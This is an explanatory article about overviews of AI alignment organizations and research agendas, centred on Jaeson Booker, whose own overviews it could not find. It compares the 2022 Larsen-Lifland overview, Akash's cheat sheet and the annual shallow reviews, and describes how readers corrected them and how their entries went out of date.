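# Jaeson Booker's Overviews of AI Alignment Organizations and Research Agendas

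## What are Booker's overviews, and what is such an overview for?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Dozens of groups do this work, and they disagree about which part of the problem matters most and how to approach it. To help outsiders understand the field, people in it write overviews, which are posts that list many organizations or lines of research and briefly summarize each. Many of these posts appear on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment, or on the EA Forum, which is for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

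Jaeson Booker is reportedly the author of several such overviews. On Manifund, a website where people seek money for charitable projects, Booker reports a background as a software engineer, AI researcher and startup founder. A 2025 proposal there, Manifund's *The AI Safety Research Fund*, lists Booker as manager of a planned grantmaking fund.

Searches found no post that names Booker as its author, so the overviews' titles, dates, purposes and intended readers are unknown, as is whether Booker revised them or posted them on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. The best lead is an earlier funding request on Manifund, *Research and engineering multi agent alignment*, in which Booker links to a LessWrong account called "prometheus". The EA Forum also has an account called Prometheus, but its owner gives no real name, and a shared username is weak evidence that Booker wrote its posts. *A brief overview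 of AI safety alignment orgs fields* covers similar ground for machine-learning researchers, but there is no evidence that Booker wrote it. This kind of overview is easier to describe in general, because other people's are easy to find.

### Organizations and agendas

An alignment organization can be a team inside a company, a nonprofit, an academic group or a handful of independent researchers. Their sizes vary widely. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) estimate that 20 to 25 people work on the alignment teams at DeepMind, an AI company with more than a thousand staff, and two to five at Aligned AI, a group founded in February 2022.

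A research agenda is a line of research with a stated problem, a method, and a reason to expect the method to help, or the document that sets these out. According to LessWrong's *Research Agendas* page, an agenda can describe work its authors are doing or would like others to do, and writing one down makes the research easier to follow and its priorities easier to debate.

Booker's own funding request contains a short example. The problem is that nobody can easily read the mass of numbers inside a large neural network. Booker proposes to build groups of AI agents and study how they interact, for instance on a Minecraft server where each "player" consists of several sub-agents with separate responsibilities such as planning, ethics and legality. Booker thinks this would help because the motives of any one member of a collective, such as a city or a stock market, matter less than the rules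 and incentives that govern the whole. Researchers would then need to interpret only the dealings between agents. That last step is open to dispute, since markets and nations go wrong too even though their members are all human, but the reasoning is at least clear enough for a reader to see where to disagree.

Booker planned to spend 40% of the time on this and another 40% on learning mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network compute. So even one person can have two agendas, and organizations often have more. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had two in 2022. Paul Christiano was looking for a way to find out what an AI system believes about the world, while Beth Barnes was building tests of whether language models could successfully seek power. Larsen and Lifland list three lines of work for Anthropic, an AI company: training a language model to be helpful,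 honest and harmless; interpretability; and measuring how performance grows with model size.

Several organizations can also share an agenda. The same overview lists interpretability under Anthropic, the startup Conjecture and the research group Redwood, and lists using AI to help with alignment research under Anthropic, Conjecture, OpenAI and Ought. An agenda can also move to a new organization. Larsen and Lifland gave a separate entry to externalized reasoning oversight, which means getting an AI to reason in ordinary language and then checking that reasoning. They described it as roughly one person's summer project, though others were pursuing the idea too. That person, Tamera Lanham, soon joined Anthropic, where a colleague suggested adding the agenda to the company's entry in another overview.

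The sorting scheme, the rule by which an overview groups its entries, therefore affects what readers can easily learn from it. If the author sorts by organization, interpretability recurs under different organizations, and it is hard to see how much of the field it occupies. Sorting by agenda fixes that but scatters Anthropic over several headings, which is little use to a reader who wants to know what Anthropic does. Larsen and Lifland's list mixes the two schemes, with entries for companies, single professors and agendas that have no organization behind them.

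### What readers want from an overview

Newcomers mostly want an overview to orient them in the field. One stated aim of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a series of annual reviews, is to help new researchers learn some of their options and the standing criticisms of each. The criticisms matter as much as the options because almost every agenda sounds sensible when its founder describes it, and a beginner knows few of the objections.

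A job seeker needs more mundane facts, such as how many people a group employs, how long it has existed, whether it is hiring, and what training would help an applicant. Even an approximate headcount is useful, because a group of three may be doing excellent work and still have no opening for years.

Funders want to know what is missing, which is a harder question. Michael Dickens wrote a rapid scan of the field for the research organization Rethink Priorities, covering 34 areas of interest and 77 organizations. In the executive summary, he asks what exists, what works, where money and talent are concentrated, and where the next dollar or full-time worker would most reduce risk. A list of organizations is enough to answer the first question and perhaps part of the third. Answering the rest requires judgments about quality and neglect, which are much easier to get wrong.

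Booker's proposal for the AI Safety Research Fund cites a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which found considerable uncertainty among researchers about which research directions reduce risk most for the effort. Booker sees the usual cost-effectiveness estimates as justifications for intuitions that funders already hold, and would rather run the fund like an angel investor's portfolio, looking for promising work that others have overlooked. When Marcus Abramovitch asked on Manifund for examples of important work that existing funders were neglecting, Booker replied mainly with organizations that had struggled to raise money, including AI Safety Camp and Apart Research. Those cases are evidence that funding is unreliable, but they are less useful for identifying agendas that nobody is pursuing. A funder needs a fairly complete overview of the field, including obscure work,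 to find those.

### Two overviews from 2022

Overviews of this kind were already familiar by 2022. Larsen and Lifland list half a dozen predecessors to their own, including Evan Hubinger's survey of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, a yearly literature review and charity comparison by a writer called Larks, and a list of organizations from the careers group 80,000 Hours. They still thought that no good source explained who was doing what in technical alignment, and why. They spent about 75 hours on their overview. Larsen wrote roughly 85% of it, mostly while taking part in SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers.

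A 24-row table at the front gives each approach's problem, method and scale. Here are five of the rows in plainer words.

| Approach | Problem | Method | Scale in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | An AI extends its goals wrongly to new situations | Work out the different ways a goal could extend | 2–5 researchers |
| ARC | An AI holds information that people cannot get at | Draw out what the AI knows; test for power-seeking | 3 researchers |
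| OpenAI | People must supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge | Train on human feedback, then automate alignment research | 30 alignment researchers, 100 on capabilities |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Conceptual work | University lab of 9 doctoral students and postdocs |
| Selection theorems | Aiming an AI reliably at things in the world | Theorems built on the idea of natural abstractions | About 2 full-time researchers |

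The longer entries below the table explain each plan and then give an opinion of it. The entry on Aligned AI uses the group's own toy example, in which every lion in a set of training pictures stands in a desert and every husky stands in snow. A classifier trained on those pictures could be telling lions from huskies or only sand from snow, since both would fit the data. Aligned AI wanted algorithms that produce all the classifiers consistent with the data, so that a second step could pick a safe one. Larsen liked the choice of problem but could not see how to combine the solution with deep learning, the method behind current AI systems.

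ARC's entry has the same structure. One model, the predictor, forecasts the world and acts in it, and ARC wanted a second, the reporter, to report the predictor's beliefs to people. The obvious training method, using answers that humans have labeled as true, rewards the reporter for modeling what a human would think. That model is simpler than the AI's own knowledge, and it is wrong wherever the human is fooled. Larsen called the problem one of the most promising angles in the field but doubted whether a solution exists even in theory.

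Such opinions are useful to a beginner, but many depend on forecasts, so a reader who rejects a forecast has reason to discount the opinions based on it. For example, the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley wants to build machines that try to maximize a human's reward without being told what it is, which gives them a reason to defer to the human. Larsen thought this might make sense outside deep learning, but he rated the approach poorly because he put about 95% on deep learning scaling all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-level ability. He and Lifland disagreed about Barnes's tests for power-seeking. Lifland was very excited by them, but Larsen thought there was about a 70% chance that AI abilities would jump too fast for such tests to help.

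The authors acknowledged that the groups had not endorsed the summaries and that the length of an entry reflected how much the authors knew about the work. They included only a few academics because they were not very familiar with academic research on alignment. Some cells in the table, including the one for Anthropic's staff, contain question marks. The authors were counting on Cunningham's Law, the idea that the quickest way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one, and to some extent it worked. Larsen partly rewrote the entry on the Center for AI Safety after an employee commented, and a comment from Jesse Clifton led to an update on the Center on Long-Term Risk.

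In the other overview, *Alignment Org Cheat Sheet* (2022), Akash tried to describe each researcher, organization or training program in a single sentence. The sheet took about six hours, and Larsen helped to edit it. Every entry starts with "Let's", as if the group were announcing its plan. Redwood's, for example, is to train and manage engineers who support ARC and other researchers, while also working on interpretability and adversarial training (training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail). Akash chose the groups that seemed most promising or popular, admitted a bias toward the ones he knew best, and referred readers who wanted more to Larsen and Lifland. The section on training programs makes the sheet more useful to a beginner than its length suggests.

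One sentence leaves little room to describe an organization. The entry for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that supports people with several different agendas, is partly a joke about how hard the institute is to summarize. Anthropic's entry caused a dispute. Zac, an Anthropic employee, commented that it badly missed the point and left out most of the company's work. Zac offered a full paragraph covering policy, the study of training methods, and an aim of not making things worse by advancing AI capabilities or speeding up a race. Akash broadened the sentence a little and linked to the comment, but would not adopt the paragraph. He wanted to avoid jargon, and he thought Anthropic's effect on capabilities and the race was debatable, so he did not want to present the company's aim as a fact about its work.

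Both had a point. The employee knew far more about what the company was doing. But a group's account of itself is partly an advertisement (Zac's ended by mentioning job openings), and a newcomer who read twenty of them would learn little about where the groups disagree. Larsen and Lifland had room to describe the plan and then object to it, while Akash mostly had to choose between the two in the cheat sheet.

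He also used the post to correct an impression he kept encountering, that many people work on AI safety and many promising agendas exist. In the notes to the *Alignment Org Cheat Sheet*, he wrote that only a few people and organizations were thinking seriously about the subject, and that many of them had not been doing so for long. He invited readers who wanted to contribute to write to him or apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker.

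Both posts are now out of date as descriptions of the field. Parts of the cheat sheet were doubtful from the start, since Akash noted that the work he listed for Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski was years old and that he was unsure what they were currently doing. The field's focus has also shifted. A reply in the discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists alignment, security, interpretability and evaluations as the main areas of technical safety organizations, with the most staff working on empirical topics such as the alignment of language models, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and robustness. In the 2022 table, testing models for dangerous abilities was half of the entry for a group of three.

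## Which organizations and agendas do the overviews list, and how are they sorted?

The text of Booker's overviews was not available, so their entries, sorting scheme and rule for inclusion are unknown. In *Funding to attend AI Conclave*, a request for money to attend a month-long AI summit, Booker mentions contributing to blog posts but identifies only one, a prize-winning LessWrong post about using consensus mechanisms (procedures by which a group reaches agreement) for alignment. The EA Forum has a post of the same name, *Using Consensus Mechanisms as an approach to Alignment* by Prometheus (2023), so the Prometheus account there is probably Booker's. The title suggests that the post proposes a single approach rather than giving an overview.

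Some of Booker's other writing does say which work is neglected. The fullest example is *AI Safety Strategy*, an EA Forum post that proposes a new volunteer organization. Booker probably wrote it, since Booker's profile on Manifund gives the title of founder of AI Safety Strategy. The post divides the work to be done into four areas according to what each would achieve:

- Lengthening timelines means delaying very powerful AI so that there is more time to make it safe. One major law might do this, or many small policies that each add a little time.
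- Accelerating alignment mostly means improving recruitment. Newcomers would know where to train, the groups training them would know what alignment organizations want, and those organizations would know where to hire.
- Coordination covers agreements between governments, between AI companies, and between factions inside one government. Examples include joint monitoring agencies and bringing in safety researchers to advise legislators.
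- Long-term planning means working out early what should happen after AGI arrives. If the rival parties could all accept the plan, they would have less reason to race or to use violence to get there first.

This scheme shows clearly that alignment depends on more than technical research, but it doesn't separate different kinds of research. Interpretability, training on human feedback and theoretical work would all fall under accelerating alignment, where the post discusses hiring and starting new groups but doesn't compare research methods. Some work also fits two areas. The post puts requirements for independent audits under coordination, but a law requiring companies to pass an audit before releasing a model could also lengthen timelines.

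According to the post, very few organizations focus on strategy, meaning a mix of governance, training newcomers and planning for alignment, and almost nobody works on it full time. The post gives no count and does not list the organizations that come closest, so the claim is hard to check. It is more plausible that few groups combine all three kinds of work than that few do any one of them.

The later proposal for a grantmaking fund on Manifund says more about technical research and names two newer forms of interpretability as promising. The first, developmental interpretability, studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, in the hope of noticing unwanted traits as they emerge. The second, which the proposal calls "representative engineering", is presumably representation engineering. Researchers in this area look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond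 to concepts such as honesty, then try to monitor or adjust those patterns to improve the model's behavior.

The proposal also favors projects that connect alignment theory with experiments on existing kinds of AI, along with "moonshot approaches", "multi-agency" and "existential resilience". It does not define the last three. They are also different kinds of category, since a moonshot is any project with a small chance of a large success, whatever its subject, while multi-agency presumably means work on systems of several interacting AIs. Booker's own plan to study groups of AI agents would fit under multi-agency, and arguably under interpretability too, because it aims to make AI systems easier to understand.

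The fund's interests are a poor guide to what Booker's overviews include. It may be sensible for a funder to look for overlooked work, but an overview that did the same would leave out many of the best-known teams. The proposal would have separate managers each handle a subfield once the fund is large enough, but it does not name the subfields.

In a comment on another project, Booker describes cooperative AI as severely underfunded, without giving funding figures. This field studies how AI systems and people can work together when their interests differ. Its researchers expect this to matter because two AIs that each serve their own user faithfully could still come into damaging conflict.

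The gaps Booker sees are close to Booker's own experience. In the AI Conclave request, Booker reports building a simulation to find ways for governments to cooperate on AI safety, designing a decentralized voting system for companies, and working on mechanism design (writing rules that lead self-interested people to a good collective result). Someone with that background may well notice problems that machine-learning researchers miss, but is also likely to consider coordination problems more important than others do.

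## How did readers use or correct the overviews, and which entries are out of date?

Without the posts, including their votes, comments and edits, we can't tell how readers used or corrected Booker's overviews, or which entries are out of date. Some discussion may have happened on the AI Safety Strategy Discord server or in the Alignment Research Newsletter, both of which Booker mentions running in the earlier funding request on Manifund. Readers did respond at length to Booker's account of the groups that fund the field, and that exchange gives some idea of how Booker handles corrections.

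### How Booker answered objections

The 2025 proposal for the AI Safety Research Fund was based partly on what other funders were failing to do. In the comments on Manifund, Booker bet that a new fund could increase donations to AI safety tenfold by approaching people outside effective altruism. Booker doubted that the Long-Term Future Fund could do this, partly because most donors aren't interested in its focus on longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority.

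Ryan Kidd then brought up the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM), which has the same grantmakers but does not focus exclusively on longtermism. Booker replied that ARM was still working out its next steps and might have the same lack of capacity. Kidd asked why a new fund with less experienced grantmakers wouldn't have that problem too, and suggested finding out what ARM lacked and helping to supply it. Booker reported having already contacted ARM, which had encouraged the creation of separate funds. This left Kidd's question about capacity mostly unanswered.

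Booker was fairly open about the plan's limits. When Neel Nanda asked for a track record or other evidence of good judgment about grants, Booker answered that the bet was on raising more money, not on choosing better projects. Booker also admitted to knowing little about AISTOF, one of the funders Abramovitch had named. But the proposal does not mention ARM, its closest competitor, so readers who skip the comments will miss it.

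The Prometheus account, presumably Booker's, has also commented on the Alignment Forum, a related site for researchers, but none of the comments collected in *All of Prometheus's Comments + Replies* corrects an overview. In one exchange, Prometheus asked whether a group of researchers rejected the need for a "pivotal act" (a single action by a few people that transforms the situation) because they thought it was unlikely to be necessary or because they worried about what such thinking would lead people to do. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, replied that it was mainly the first, though they also disliked the framing.

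### Corrections to other people's overviews

A low score on one of Booker's posts would be weak evidence that nobody used it, because readers can find an overview useful without voting or commenting. Austin Witte's *A Brief Overview of AI Safety/Alignment Orgs, Fields, Researchers, and Resources* (2023), the post for machine-learning researchers mentioned earlier, had 18 points and one comment at least two years after publication. Charlie Steiner wrote that comment after finding the post perfect to point someone to, and gave it a belated upvote. Other readers may have shared the link without voting.

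Larger overviews attract corrections from the people in them. Under Larsen and Lifland's 2022 post, a DeepMind employee responded to a remark about not knowing what the company's technical alignment work looked like by saying that its two alignment teams did "a lot of stuff". The employee listed, with links, the approaches in the overview that the teams had worked on since late 2020, but warned that these were things particular people had done and might not represent the views of even the safety team. The list filled a gap, since a reader going by organization would have missed much of DeepMind's work. It was less useful for identifying the teams' priorities, because a big team will have done at least some work on many things that are not central to its plans.

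The comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the second in the series of annual reviews, contain more precise corrections. One reader went line by line through an entry on a small theoretical group that included Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood:

- The entry gave the group's target as the worst case, meaning that its research should work even if alignment turns out to be as hard as it could be. The reader called this "definitely not worst-case" and proposed "pessimistic-case".
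- The estimate of full-time staff was 1 to 10. The reader put it at 2, averaged over 2024.
- The list of names lacked José Pedro Faustino.
- The group did not intend to solve most of the problems listed in the entry. It hoped to understand them better by stating them formally, so that others could avoid, postpone or solve them.

The reply was "Done, thanks!" Someone close to the work could supply these facts in a few minutes, while an outsider might search for hours and still have to guess the headcount. The last correction is probably the most important, because without it a beginner would judge the group harshly for failing to solve problems it was only trying to define.

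One reader pointed out that the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative was missing. Another objected to the reviewers' remark that the field was continuing to turn from alignment toward control, which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if its goals are bad. Control seemed to this reader like giving up, especially with beings smarter than people. That may be a good objection to the field's priorities, but it doesn't show that the reviewers described them wrongly.

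### What the annual reviews add

The series began in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. The reviewers argued that people can't allocate resources well without knowing where resources are going now, and that most existing maps of alignment research were too old to help. Larsen and Lifland's overview was then only about a year old. The reviewers also complained that the field had no common knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned or renamed, or why. They wanted to help readers who had heard an exciting idea at a conference and wondered what became of it.

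At least one reader used it much this way, returning to the 2023 review as a reminder of which agendas different organizations were pursuing. A second reader expected such clarity to be rare, because upkeep takes a lot of effort and the list was now "subject to optimization pressure". Presumably, once funders and job seekers rely on a list, groups have a reason to influence how they appear on it. The upkeep has continued, with new editions in 2024 and 2025. Such influence is harder to rule out, because the people best placed to correct an entry usually gain from a flattering one.

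The same reader thought that most of the work that would eventually matter for alignment was being done under other names, such as differential geometry or control theory (the engineering discipline), and that people would see the connection later. If so, even a thorough search for alignment research would miss it. There is no obvious remedy, because nobody can list every branch of mathematics that might help.

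In the 2024 edition, the reviewers acknowledged that many of the most interesting items had ended up under "miscellaneous", which suggested to them that their categories were wrong. They also renamed "prosaic alignment", a common term for work on AI built with current methods, to "iterative alignment", because they thought a category's name should be one its members would endorse. That seems fair to the researchers, but it makes older lists harder to match with newer ones. Booker's 2025 proposal, for instance, still uses "prosaic".

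The reviewers linked to one researcher's opinion of the year's best work instead of commenting on quality themselves. This probably makes the entries less contentious than Larsen and Lifland's, but a beginner loses the judgments that made the 2022 overview so useful. The 2024 edition also identifies the for-profit alignment companies outside the big AI developers (Conjecture, Goodfire, Leap and AE Studio), which a prospective donor would want to know.

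By 2025 the review was far too large for one person to maintain easily. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the team went through every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and organized about 800 links. They spent only about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects. The review covers technical work and leaves out policy and strategy, so it would exclude much of Booker's *AI Safety Strategy*.

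For technical subjects, though, the review can make a single author's impressions easier to check. Booker called cooperative AI severely underfunded but gave no figure. The review's website has an entry on a closely related agenda, *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, which tries to use or extend game theory to predict how AI agents will behave, alone and in groups. The entry names eight researchers and three organizations and estimates 10 full-time staff in total. That is very few, which fits Booker's claim, although staff numbers don't measure funding and the entry covers only the theoretical side.

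The entry also gives a different reason for the work than Booker, who hopes that a collective of AIs will be simpler to align than a single one. The reviewers argue that strategic AI agents may first emerge in a world with many AIs, or may already be doing so, while traditional safety research has concentrated on single, idealized agents. One can accept that argument without sharing Booker's optimism. The entry also spells Alan Chan's name two different ways, which the two hours spent on it may explain.

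### How entries go out of date

An entry can become wrong even if the organization keeps its name. Neuronpedia started with an idea for a game but now produces open-source interpretability tools, which DeepMind and Anthropic use, so an early description of it would mislead anyone looking for research tools. *Regranting in 2026*, a look back at grants made through Manifund, includes Neuronpedia among the successes.

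Lists of organizations can also miss important work done outside any organization. In January 2024 Dan Hendrycks directed $190,000 through Manifund to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate. The money paid for consultants to help write about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. The questions became the WMDP benchmark, the standard test of such knowledge in research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training.

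Sequent, a new organization that works on alignment theory, appears in none of the 2022 entries described above, so someone using an older list to choose a theory group would not learn about it. *Sequent* justifies the organization partly by criticizing groups that older lists do include. Several nonprofits work on alignment theory, but in Sequent's view none has yet changed how companies build the most advanced AI systems, and doing so within two or three years would be immensely difficult. Sequent knows of no single approach that is very likely to work, so it wants to pursue many at once inside one large organization, where researchers can share results and engineering costs. It also hopes to automate some of the research, which small nonprofits would struggle to afford. Whether size will help is still unknown.

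### Who counts as working on alignment

How long a list should be depends heavily on what its author means by alignment. In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, neither of whom works on alignment, published a LessWrong post titled *PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment*. They distinguish "production alignment", making current models behave well, from the more ambitious task of aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They grant that the first may help with the second, and give chain-of-thought monitoring, or checking the reasoning that a model writes out, as one example. They also note, without calling it a mistake, that many researchers align today's models to get help with aligning later ones, and hope that this will keep working up to superintelligence.

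PulseAugur's *AI Safety Community Focuses Little on Direct Superintelligent Alignment*, an automated summary apparently of the same post, suggests how short their list would be. It mentions ARC, Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and a few people scattered around universities. Evaluations of what models can do, risk assessment and policy count only as related work.

The disagreement is mostly about whether methods that work on present models will carry over to much more capable ones. Someone who expected OpenAI's 2022 plan for automating alignment research to work would have counted OpenAI's 30 alignment researchers as working on the central problem, while someone who doubted the plan might have counted none of them. Nguyen and Barnett's title therefore sounds more like a headcount than it is, but it is a useful warning against taking a long list as a sign that plenty of people are working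 on superintelligence.

Other authors count a much wider range of work as AI safety. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* asked whether its count covered only misalignment or also misuse and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI. The reply was that the counted work addressed a variety of risks, including misalignment and misuse. Dickens goes further and includes work on getting AI systems to consider animals' interests, which he estimates receives less than 5% of AI safety resources. He suggests asking AI companies to test for this when they refine their models after the main training run.

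Booker's strategy post probably fits best with Dickens's report, which also covers policy. A count of technical safety staff would leave out the post's proposals for laws and treaties. Nguyen and Barnett would probably keep only the part about recruiting alignment researchers, and only if the recruits went on to work on superintelligence.
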